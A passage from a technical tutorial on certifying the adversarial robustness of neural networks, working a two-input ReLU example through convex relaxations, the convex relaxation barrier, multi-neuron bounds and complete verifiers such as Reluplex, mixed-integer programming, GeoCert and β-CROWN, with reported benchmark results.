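Linear bounds still treat each ReLU separately. At the input (1, 0), z1, z2, h1 and h2 all equal 1, but the upper lines allow h1 and h2 to both reach 1.5. The verifier therefore keeps the relation between z1 and z2 but loses part of the relation between h1 and h2.

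Linear bounds are exact if every neuron is stable. At the input (1, 0), for example, the margin is 0.5 and the maximum safe radius is 0.25. Both arguments stay positive at any radius up to 0.25, so linear bounds certify every radius below 0.25. Interval propagation reaches only 0.125, because it loses the relation between z1 and z2 even when the network is linear.

The verifier needs the bounds l and u for every unstable neuron before it can draw the lines. It gets them by running the same backward substitution from each hidden layer. Salman, Yang and colleagues note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that this makes the total computation grow with the square of the number of layers. The procedure doesn't require an optimisation solver, so it can handle quite large networks.

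### Choosing the lower line

The upper line is the best possible, but the slope α of the lower line is a free choice. Fast-Lin, an early algorithm, makes the two lines parallel by setting α to u/(u − l). CROWN and DeepPoly set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. The area is u·(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and |l|·(u − l)/2 for α = 1, so they use 1 when u is larger than |l|. If z ranges from −1 to 3, the area is 6 for α = 0, 2 for α = 1 and 3 for parallel lines.

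The relaxation with the smallest area doesn't always give the best bound on the margin. Suppose the margin includes the term h − z/2, where z ranges from −1 to 1. The term's true minimum is 0. With a lower slope of α, the bound is the minimum of (α − 1/2)·z, which is −|α − 1/2|. Slopes of 0 and 1 both give −0.5, while a slope of 1/2 gives the exact minimum, 0.

A verifier can therefore improve the bound by adjusting the slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, does this with gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the slopes in the direction that raises the bound. The tool tunes the bounds on the hidden layers and the output together.

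Tuning doesn't help with the two-input network, because both neurons have negative coefficients in the margin and the lower lines never enter the calculation.

### Zonotopes, star sets and the triangle

A zonotope describes all the neurons of a layer in terms of shared variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. For the two-input network with r = 1, we can write x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so that z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. An unstable ReLU becomes a strip between two parallel lines with a slope of u/(u − l), and a new variable specifies the position within the strip:

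h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2

h2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2.

The sum h1 + h2 is e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which is at most 3, so the margin is again at least −0.5. The shared variables keep the relation between z1 and z2, but e3 and e4 vary independently. The strip also allows h1 to be as low as −1, although a ReLU's output can't be negative. Interval propagation excludes negative values, so it can give a tighter bound on an individual neuron, and some verifiers calculate both bounds and keep the tighter one.

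The triangle relaxation combines both natural lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, with the upper line. These three constraints form a triangle, which is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph. A set is convex if it includes the whole line segment between any two of its points. A verifier solves a linear program to find the smallest margin that these constraints allow.

With the same ranges for the arguments, this program is at least as precise as intervals, zonotopes or linear bounds, because the triangle lies inside the shapes those methods use. But it takes much more computation, because finding the tightest range for one hidden neuron requires solving two linear programs, and a large network can have millions of neurons.

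A star set also describes a layer through shared variables, but it can impose any linear constraints on them. A zonotope is a star set whose only constraints keep each variable between −1 and 1. The additional constraints let a star set represent the triangle, but a verifier must then solve linear programs to extract bounds. If the verifier instead splits each unstable ReLU into its two cases, star sets can describe the output exactly, but the number of sets can double with each split.

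| Method | What it keeps | Main cost | Margin at r = 1 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | A range for each neuron | About two runs of the network | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| Zonotopes | Shared variables and a strip for each unstable ReLU | One more variable for each unstable ReLU | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Linear bounds | One upper and one lower line per ReLU | Grows with the square of the number of layers | −0.5 | 0.833 |
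| Triangle, or a star set that represents it | Three lines for each unstable ReLU | Two linear programs per neuron | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Exact answer | – | – | 0.5 | 1.25 |

Zonotopes, linear bounds and the triangle relaxation give the same answer here because they use the same upper line. The triangle relaxation still allows h1 and h2 to be 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

All of these set representations are still used. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN came first, PyRAT and CORA came third and fourth with zonotopes, and NNV and nnenum came fifth and sixth with star sets. The ranking doesn't show which representation is best, because the tools also split problems into cases and run on different hardware.

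### How the loss grows with depth

In a network where each layer outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs, with biases large enough to keep every ReLU positive, two consecutive layers return the original inputs multiplied by 2, plus a constant. The true half-width of each range therefore doubles every two layers. Interval propagation doubles it at every layer, so after 20 layers its ranges are 2^10 = 1,024 times too wide. Linear bounds remain exact because every neuron is stable.

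Errors from unstable neurons also build up in linear bounds. Suppose we add a neuron k = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 2) to the two-input network with r = 1. Since h1 + h2 never exceeds 2, k is always zero. But linear bounds allow h1 + h2 to reach 3, so the verifier treats k as unstable and allows it to reach 1. If k has a weight of −10 in the margin, k alone can lower the calculated margin by 10.

Salman and colleagues point out that such gaps can be a particular problem for very deep networks and for recurrent ones, which apply the same layer many times. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bound against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) compares several bounding algorithms on randomly weighted networks with two hidden layers, and all the bounds loosen as the layers widen or the radius grows. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable and moves the upper line further from the ReLU.

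### Working back from the output

The methods so far fix a radius and bound how low the margin can fall. Peck, Roels and colleagues (2017), in *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, instead start with how much the output must change to alter the decision and work backward to calculate how much each earlier layer must change. They derive a rule for each common type of layer, including fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. At the input, the calculation gives a size below which no adversarial perturbation can exist.

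A simple version for the two-input network starts from the output. To change the decision at (0, 0), h1 + h2 must rise from 0 to 2.5, so h1 or h2 must change by at least 1.25. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so that neuron's argument must also change by at least 1.25. Each argument is a sum or difference of x1 and x2, so at least one input must change by at least 0.625.

This gives a certified radius without trying several radii. But the radius, 0.625, is the same one that interval propagation certifies, and for the same reason.

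Peck and colleagues tested their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found no adversarial example that violated them. However, the bounds were very loose. One referee noted in NIPS's published reviews of the paper (2017) that the smallest adversarial perturbations found with the fast gradient sign method were several orders of magnitude larger. The referee suggested that the bounds for individual layers might not be tight enough, but also that a stronger attack might find smaller perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the bounds.

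### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to improve these bounds, and Salman and colleagues asked how much better such methods could become. They considered all methods that replace each activation function separately with a convex set, using a range for that function's input. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle. Solving the linear program with the tightest ranges that the triangles allow therefore gives the best result any such method can achieve, a limit they call the convex relaxation barrier.

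Some verifiers appeared to avoid the limit of the triangle relaxation by solving a dual problem. They assign a penalty to violating each of the network's equations and search for the penalties that give the highest lower bound on the margin, rather than for the worst input. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound obtained this way equals the best triangle bound, even if the dual problem starts from the exact ReLU equations, because penalizing violations in effect replaces each ReLU with its triangle.

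To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues calculated the best triangle bound for trained networks. This required solving linear programs for every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes. They compared the result with a fast linear-bound algorithm, an exact solver limited to one hour per problem, and an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the image to increase the network's error while keeping it inside the neighbourhood.

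The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The first three percentage columns give certified accuracies, calculated from the error bounds that Salman and colleagues report. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the exact solver found no adversarial example.

| Training | L∞ radius | Linear bounds | Best triangle bound | Exact solver | Not refuted |
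|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 86.6% | 90.0% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For tight linear bounds | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |
| For tight linear bounds | 0.3 | 33.2% | 39.8% | 40.2% | 40.2% |

The clearest evidence of a barrier is in the third row, where even the best triangle bound certifies only 38.4% of images, while the exact solver certifies 65.6%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust, but no method of this type can certify them. The gap may be larger, because the solver ran out of time on some of the remaining images.

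The last two rows show that the barrier depends on the network. When a network is trained for tight linear bounds, which a later section covers, a better relaxation can improve on them only slightly at a radius of 0.1. At 0.3, the best triangle bound is within half a percentage point of the exact answer, but this network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed test images.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues estimated the maximum safe radius for ten images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The PGD estimate was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius on MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. This is weaker evidence that the certified bounds are loose than the comparison with the exact solver, because the samples are small and PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples.

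The barrier doesn't apply to methods that consider more than one neuron's pre-activation value at a time. Semidefinite relaxations, for example, rewrite each ReLU as a quadratic constraint and can account for interactions between neurons in the same layer. Salman and colleagues note that these relaxations are tighter than the triangle relaxation on some networks but can be looser on others, such as networks with a single neuron per layer.

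### A tighter relaxation of one neuron

The triangle relaxation uses only the range of a neuron's argument, although the range of each input to that argument is also available. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) uses these input ranges to derive the smallest convex set that contains every possible combination of a neuron's inputs and output.

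For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), this gives two upper limits instead of one:

h1 ≤ x1 + r and h1 ≤ x2 + r.

The first holds because x2 is at most r, so x1 + x2 can't exceed x1 + r, which is never negative. The second follows in the same way. Their average is the triangle's upper line, z1/2 + r, so the two limits together are tighter than the triangle. The corresponding limits for h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) are

h2 ≤ x1 + r and h2 ≤ r − x2.

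Adding h1 ≤ x2 + r to h2 ≤ r − x2 cancels x2 and leaves h1 + h2 ≤ 2r. The margin is then at least 2.5 − 2r, and this bound is exact. It equals 0.5 at r = 1, and the method certifies every radius below 1.25.

A neuron with many inputs has far more of these limits. With d inputs, there can be as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ items from d. This is two for d = 2, but about 5 × 10^30 for d = 100. That is too many to list, but a verifier can instead use an algorithm from Tjandraatmadja and colleagues that takes any proposed solution and finds the limit it violates most, or confirms that it violates none. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to d.

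The verifier can therefore add the limits as cutting planes. It solves the triangle program, finds the limits that the solution violates, adds them and solves the program again. Each new constraint cuts off the impossible solution without excluding any values the network can produce. In the two-input network, the triangle program may return (1, 0) with h1 = h2 = 1.5. At this input, the limits x2 + r and r − x2 both equal 1, which is less than 1.5, so the verifier adds them and obtains the exact answer.

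Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested this method, called OptC2V, and a faster one called FastC2V, which improves the upper lines in DeepPoly without solving a linear program. They used the first 1,000 test images for each network, excluding those it misclassified. They also included published results for kPoly, which relaxes several neurons in a layer together. The table gives the number of images certified on four MNIST networks, with the average time per image in brackets.

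| Method | 6 layers of 100 neurons | 9 layers of 200 neurons | Small convolutional | Large convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 652 (7.4 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 691 (16 s) |
| Triangle program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 242 (23 s) | 743 (25 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 436 (55 s) | 771 (102 s) |
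| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 |
| No adversarial example found | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on three of these four networks and took much less time. Using a single well-chosen upper limit for each neuron can therefore certify more images than solving the triangle program. OptC2V certified the most images on three networks, but took up to four times as long as the triangle program.

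On the six-layer network, kPoly certified 441 images, while gradient-based attacks found no adversarial example for 842, leaving 401 undecided. The gap was much smaller on the large convolutional network because its training had made it easier to certify.

### Relaxing several neurons together

A joint relaxation encloses the outputs of several neurons in one convex set. In the two-input network, z1 and z2 satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2r for every input in the square. A relaxation that uses this bound can add the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2r, which again gives the exact margin. The constraint would not be valid if the relaxation used only the separate ranges of z1 and z2, because those ranges allow the point (2r, 2r).

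Enclosing more neurons at once is more precise but takes longer. However much computing power it has, a verifier that treats one layer at a time can't obtain exact bounds for every network this way, even if it encloses each layer in the smallest possible convex set. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved this in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024).

Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

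u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5).

The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The first layer can produce (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not the point halfway between them, (1, 1). The smallest output over the square is 1, but any convex set that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), where the output would be 0. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, the smallest margin would be 0.5 and the network would be robust, but the best lower bound from a relaxation that uses such a set would be at most −0.5. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

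Relaxing several consecutive layers together solves this problem, but Mao and colleagues proved that it doesn't work in general. They separate the two parts of the network with layers that only copy their inputs. With enough of these layers, the relaxation can't cover both parts at once, and it allows the impossible point again. For any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, relaxing that fraction at a time is inexact for some network. Only a relaxation of the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem.

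The result also applies to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues have since formalised their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, using a tool they describe in a 2026 publication.

They also prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be computed by at least one ReLU network for which a joint relaxation gives exact bounds. Given any ReLU network and input region, we can add layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum over that region. This doesn't change the output for any input in the region, but it keeps the relaxation's bounds within the true range. The construction is no use for certification because it requires knowing the true minimum and maximum in advance.

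The triangle can't achieve this even for the larger of two numbers. For inputs between 0 and 1, we can compute

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The triangle's upper line for the ReLU is (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, so the bound on the output is (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), while the true maximum is 1. A relaxation that also includes x2 can add the constraint ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, which lowers the bound to 1. This is one of the constraints that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derive for a single neuron. Mao and colleagues classify it as a multi-neuron constraint because it involves a value from another neuron in the layer. They extend the construction to any number of inputs by taking the maximum of two values at a time.

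For a network that we can't rewrite, the remaining option is to divide the neighbourhood into smaller regions and bound each one separately. Mao and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation of each layer becomes exact once every layer maps each region to a convex set. This can happen while some neurons are still unstable, so a joint relaxation may need fewer regions than the triangle relaxation. In one of their examples, it needs exponentially fewer regions than DeepPoly, although each region takes longer to bound. They conclude that a complete verifier can't rely on convex relaxations alone and should use them to bound the cases that splitting creates.

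## How do complete verifiers reach a definite answer?

When a relaxation leaves an input undecided, a verifier can settle it by splitting the neighbourhood into cases. Solving a linear program for every on/off pattern of the unstable neurons, as described earlier, always gives a definite answer, but u unstable neurons create up to 2^u cases for each competing class. Complete verifiers are therefore practical only when they can rule out many cases at once.

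### Branch and bound on the two-input network

Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole neighbourhood with a relaxation. If the bound isn't positive, it picks an unstable neuron, creates one case for each side of zero, and bounds each case separately. A positive bound proves a case, and the verifier splits the remaining cases again.

For the two-input network at r = 1, linear bounds give this tree:

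| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | Split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Close |
| z1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | Split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | Close |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | Close |

If z1 ≤ 0, then h1 is zero and h2 is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 equals z1, but the upper line for h2 is still z2/2 + 1. This gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − z1 − (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2,

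which is −0.5 at (1, 1). The line allows h2 to be 1 at this input, although its true value is 0. Splitting on z2 removes the error, and both remaining cases close.

The tree has five nodes and three leaves, while the full list has four cases. The reduction is small here but grows quickly with the number of neurons. If a verifier closes a case after fixing ten of 100 unstable neurons, it avoids solving 2^90, or about 10^27, separate linear programs.

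At r = 1.3 the last case doesn't close, because its margin is exactly 2.5 − 2·x1, which falls to −0.1 at (1.3, 0). This input is therefore an adversarial example. Branch and bound is likewise complete because a case's bound is exact once the case specifies the side of every unstable neuron, so the case either closes or yields an adversarial example.

### Reluplex

Reluplex, from 2017, postpones splitting. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which gives every variable a value and repeatedly corrects those outside their bounds. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It first corrects variables that are out of bounds, then input-output pairs that don't satisfy the function. It splits a neuron into two cases only after correcting the same pair five times.

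To look for an adversarial example in the two-input network at r = 1.3, Reluplex would need h1 + h2 to reach 2.5. One possible sequence of corrections is:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise h1 to reach the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Raise z1 to match h1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 |
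| Raise h2 to match z2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.6 |

All the conditions now hold, so (1.3, 1.2) is an adversarial example, and the search needed no split.

Reluplex also tightens the variables' bounds as it runs, which can prove robustness without a split. At r = 1, h1 and h2 are each at most 2. Suppose an adversarial example exists, so that h1 + h2 is at least 2.5. Then each must be at least 0.5, so both neurons are on. But in that case h1 + h2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2, a contradiction. This argument is shorter than the tree above because it starts by assuming that an adversarial example exists.

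A contradiction may also depend on a split several levels up. If it follows from the fifth of eight nested splits, Reluplex can undo the last three at once, a technique known in SMT solving as conflict analysis. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that NeuralSAT, which came second, uses a related technique that also learns from each contradiction.

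The tests in *Reluplex* used the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, Reluplex found a solution to each in 93 seconds or less. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, solved three in one second each and timed out on the other five, which required splitting. Of four general-purpose SMT solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none.

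Proofs took much longer. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in 110 hours total, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. The deepest chain of nested splits averaged 47, far fewer than the 300 neurons in each network. Splitting about 10% of the neurons often tightened the bounds enough to fix all the others.

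Reluplex also tested pointwise robustness at five inputs to one network. The table shows three of them.

| L∞ radius | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Proof, 57 s | Proof, 1 s | Proof, 6 s |
| 0.025 | Proof, 609 s | Proof, 53 s | Proof, 221 s |
| 0.05 | Adversarial example, 24 s | Proof, 99 s | Proof, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | Adversarial example, 239 s | Proof, 436 s | Proof, 4,344 s |
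| 0.1 | Adversarial example, 135 s | Proof, 863 s | Proof, 14,560 s |

For input 5, a radius ten times larger made the proof take about 2,400 times as long.

### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used one such variable, a, to record whether an unstable ReLU is on. If the argument z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, these constraints describe the output h exactly:

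h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a is 0 or 1.

If a = 0, the third constraint forces h to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z. An optimisation solver can then search for the smallest margin or the nearest adversarial example.

The solver uses branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, solves the resulting linear program, and then splits on variables with fractional values. In the two-input network at r = 1, relaxing a gives h ≤ 2·a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2·a. Adding these and halving gives h ≤ z/2 + 1, the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The first bound is therefore again −0.5.

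The search depends heavily on l and u. If z ranges from −1 to 9, the relaxed constraints allow h to reach 0.9 at z = 0, where its true value is 0. Some earlier encodings used the same magnitude for both limits, so z would range from −9 to 9 and h could reach 4.5 at the same point.

Tjeng and colleagues first estimate each neuron's range by interval propagation, then solve linear programs to tighten the ranges only of neurons that still appear unstable. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image at an L∞ radius of 0.1, including 0.08 seconds for the final search. With limits symmetric about zero, the final search alone took 133 seconds, and the total rose to 77 minutes because computing the ranges became much slower.

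On the same network, branch and bound explored an average of only 1.9 nodes per image, although the average of 121 unstable neurons allows about 2.7 × 10^36 cases. The solver reached a definite answer for all 10,000 test images in about ten hours on eight processors, and 95.6% were both correctly classified and robust. The paper describes this as the first exact measurement of its kind for an MNIST classifier.

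On small MNIST networks, the verifier found the nearest adversarial example 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although the Reluplex times came from an earlier publication. The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. The verifier left 0.31% of the test images undecided, but the network misclassified 73% of the test images without any perturbation.

### Searching outwards through the activation regions

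GeoCert (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) examines cases in order of their distance from the input, which branch and bound doesn't have to do. It starts in the activation region that contains the input and finds the nearest point on the decision boundary in that region, if there is one. It then calculates the distance to each neighbouring region, where one ReLU's input has the opposite sign, and visits the nearest unvisited region next. Each of these calculations is a convex program that minimises a distance subject to linear constraints.

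In the two-input network, suppose GeoCert starts at (−1, 0), where both neurons are off. The margin is 2.5 throughout this region, so the decision boundary doesn't cross it. Two neighbouring regions, each with one neuron on, begin at an L∞ distance of 0.5 from the starting point. In both, the nearest point on the decision boundary is 1.75 away. The last region, where both neurons are on, begins at a distance of 1, which is less than 1.75, so GeoCert must check it too. The boundary there is 2.25 away, so the maximum safe radius is 1.75, as in the first section.

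This search finds the maximum safe radius without bisection. If it stops early, the distance to the next region is still a lower bound on that radius, unless the search has already found a closer adversarial example.

In deeper networks, each layer subdivides the regions of the layer before. GeoCert checks for neighbouring regions across every neuron in every layer at once. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) introduces LayerCert, which orders the search by layer instead. LayerCert starts with the regions that the first layer creates and subdivides a region only when it is the nearest unexplored one.

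LayerCert calculates one distance for each region at each level, while GeoCert may repeat the calculation when it reaches the same region from different neighbours. LayerCert's programs for the early layers are also smaller because they omit the constraints from later layers. Lim and colleagues proved that each program LayerCert solves corresponds to a distinct GeoCert program with at least the same constraints. Apart from certain ties, LayerCert therefore never solves more programs than GeoCert when both searches run to completion with the same distance measure.

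The layers also make it easier to discard regions. If interval propagation shows that a first-layer region contains no decision boundary within the radius, LayerCert discards all its subdivisions too. It can also use a linear bound to limit the search to one side of a hyperplane. In the two-input network at r = 1, the previous section's bound is

margin ≥ 0.5 − x1,

so every adversarial example in the square must have x1 ≥ 0.5, and the search can begin there.

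Lim and colleagues compared the methods on 12 small networks that distinguish the digits 1 and 7, with 100 images per network and a limit of 30 minutes per image. They also tested a GeoCert variant that adds the margin divided by a Lipschitz constant to each distance, much as DeepGame does. The table gives the average number of convex programs for four of the networks, with the average time in brackets.

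| Hidden layers × neurons | GeoCert | GeoCert with Lipschitz constant | Basic LayerCert | LayerCert with both kinds of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 20 | 82 (9.5 s) | 61 (8.8 s) | 44 (3.4 s) | 30 (2.1 s) |
| 3 × 20 | 3,298 (212 s) | 1,055 (90 s) | 1,618 (63 s) | 613 (23 s) |
| 2 × 50 | 1,740 (253 s) | 507 (118 s) | 1,620 (112 s) | 378 (24 s) |
| 3 × 50 | 1,567 (410 s) | 924 (317 s) | 3,132 (240 s) | 1,844 (128 s) |

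LayerCert with bounds was the fastest of these four methods on all four networks. Its higher program count in the last row doesn't contradict the theorem, because every method timed out on at least one image for that network, and a faster method can solve more programs before the time limit. These networks had at most 200 hidden neurons. Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with branch and bound to future work.

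### Fast bounds on graphics processors

Earlier branch-and-bound verifiers often solved a linear program for each case, which is slow and hard to run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). Linear bounds are much faster to compute, but the version in the previous section uses the conditions that define a case only to replace the split neurons with their exact formulas.

Suppose the two-input network had a third neuron with the argument x1 − 0.5. In the case z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, adding the two conditions gives 2·x1 ≤ 0, so the third neuron must be off. But the upper bound on its argument over the whole square is still 0.5.

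Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, include the conditions by giving each one a multiplier β that can't be negative. In this example,

x1 − 0.5 ≤ x1 − 0.5 − β1·z1 − β2·z2,

because z1 and z2 are both at most zero in this case. Setting β1 and β2 to 1/2 cancels x1 and lowers the bound from 0.5 to −0.5, which proves that the neuron is off.

The multipliers also detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose the verifier creates a case in which z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 and the third neuron is on. No input meets all three conditions, but a method that ignores them might never close the case. For any t ≥ 0, the expression

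margin + (t/2)·z1 + (t/2)·z2 − t·(x1 − 0.5) = margin + t/2

would have to be at most the margin at any input in the case. Increasing t raises the lower bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty.

β-CROWN tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines, and as with the slopes, every allowed setting gives a valid bound. Wang and colleagues proved that the best setting gives the same bound as the linear program with the same neuron ranges, and that branch and bound with β-CROWN is sound and complete.

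They tested it on 100 robustness problems for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per problem. The table shows the results for the first network. BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which neuron to split.

| Method | Average time | Average branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer solver with random splits | 2,850 s | – | 68% |
| Linear programs with BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
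| Linear bounds that ignore the split conditions | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN with BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN with FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

With the same splitting rule, the verifier based on linear programs processed about 0.4 branches per second, while β-CROWN processed about 2,250. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since β-CROWN bounds many branches at once on a GPU and the results for the other methods came from their own authors.

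A verifier can also stop branch and bound after a few minutes and leave the remaining inputs undecided. On the four MNIST networks from the previous section's last table, β-CROWN certified 699, 735, 727 and 793 of 1,000 images, 22 to 291 more per network than the best relaxation. On the small convolutional network, all but 732 images were misclassified or successfully attacked, and β-CROWN certified 727 of those 732, leaving five undecided. For the two networks without convolutional layers, Wang and colleagues first used mixed-integer programming to tighten some neuron ranges, which took most of the time limit.

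Splitting also certified more images than a semidefinite relaxation that takes far more computation. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN, which uses splitting, certified 70.5% of images in an average of 21 seconds each, while the semidefinite relaxation certified 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

### Clipping the neighbourhood

β-CROWN can tighten the ranges of hidden neurons for each new case, but doing so for every neuron is too slow in practice. Implementations usually calculate the ranges once for the whole neighbourhood and reuse them, even though each split makes the true ranges smaller. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, update them more cheaply by using linear bounds that the verifier has already computed.

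Their simpler method, relaxed clipping, cuts away parts of the neighbourhood that need no further checking. The bound margin ≥ 0.5 − x1 fails to certify the whole square at r = 1, but it does certify the part where x1 < 0.5. In the remaining rectangle, z1 and z2 each range from −0.5 to 2 instead of −2 to 2. The upper line for each ReLU becomes h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4, which gives

margin ≥ 2.5 − 0.8·(z1 + z2) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6·x1.

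This is at least 0.1 in the rectangle, so the network is certified at r = 1 without any splits.

The linear conditions from neuron splits can also shrink the neighbourhood, but relaxed clipping always represents the remaining set as a box. The condition z1 ≤ 0 removes half of the square and leaves a triangle, but the smallest box around that triangle is the whole square. Complete clipping avoids this loss by bounding selected neurons directly over the remaining set. For example, a neuron's argument 2·x1 + x2 can reach 3 over the square but only 1 over the triangle, because it equals x1 + z1, where x1 is at most 1 and z1 is at most 0.

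Complete clipping calculates these limits with multipliers, as β-CROWN does. For a single condition, the algorithm finds the best multiplier exactly by sorting at most one candidate value per input. For several conditions, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, this adjustment took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for a linear-programming solver limited to ten iterations. The two methods' bounds were about equally accurate.

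On the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN created 7.2 million cases without clipping, 3.1 million with relaxed clipping and 1.5 million with complete clipping. But complete clipping took longer than relaxed clipping, 169 seconds compared with 151, because each case required more work. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks for computer systems, complete clipping created 20% fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long.

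The gains on image classifiers were smaller. On 200 robustness problems from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, β-CROWN proved 119 without clipping and 126 with it. BICCOS, a version of the verifier that adds cutting planes, proved 121 and 131 respectively. As many as 168 might be provable, so dozens remained undecided.

### What decides the running time

A large network can be easier to verify than a small one. The table shows averages from Tjeng and colleagues for five MNIST networks at an L∞ radius of 0.1. The fourth column gives the average number of the nine competing classes that the verifier ruled out before the main search.

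| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable neurons | Classes ruled out | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, for tight bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, for tight bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| Two layers of 200, on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
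| One layer of 500, for tight semidefinite bounds | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The number of unstable neurons is a better guide to verification time than network size, although the first and last rows show that it doesn't determine the time by itself. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long per image as the one with 48,064. The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with more unstable neurons took nearly 40 times as long.

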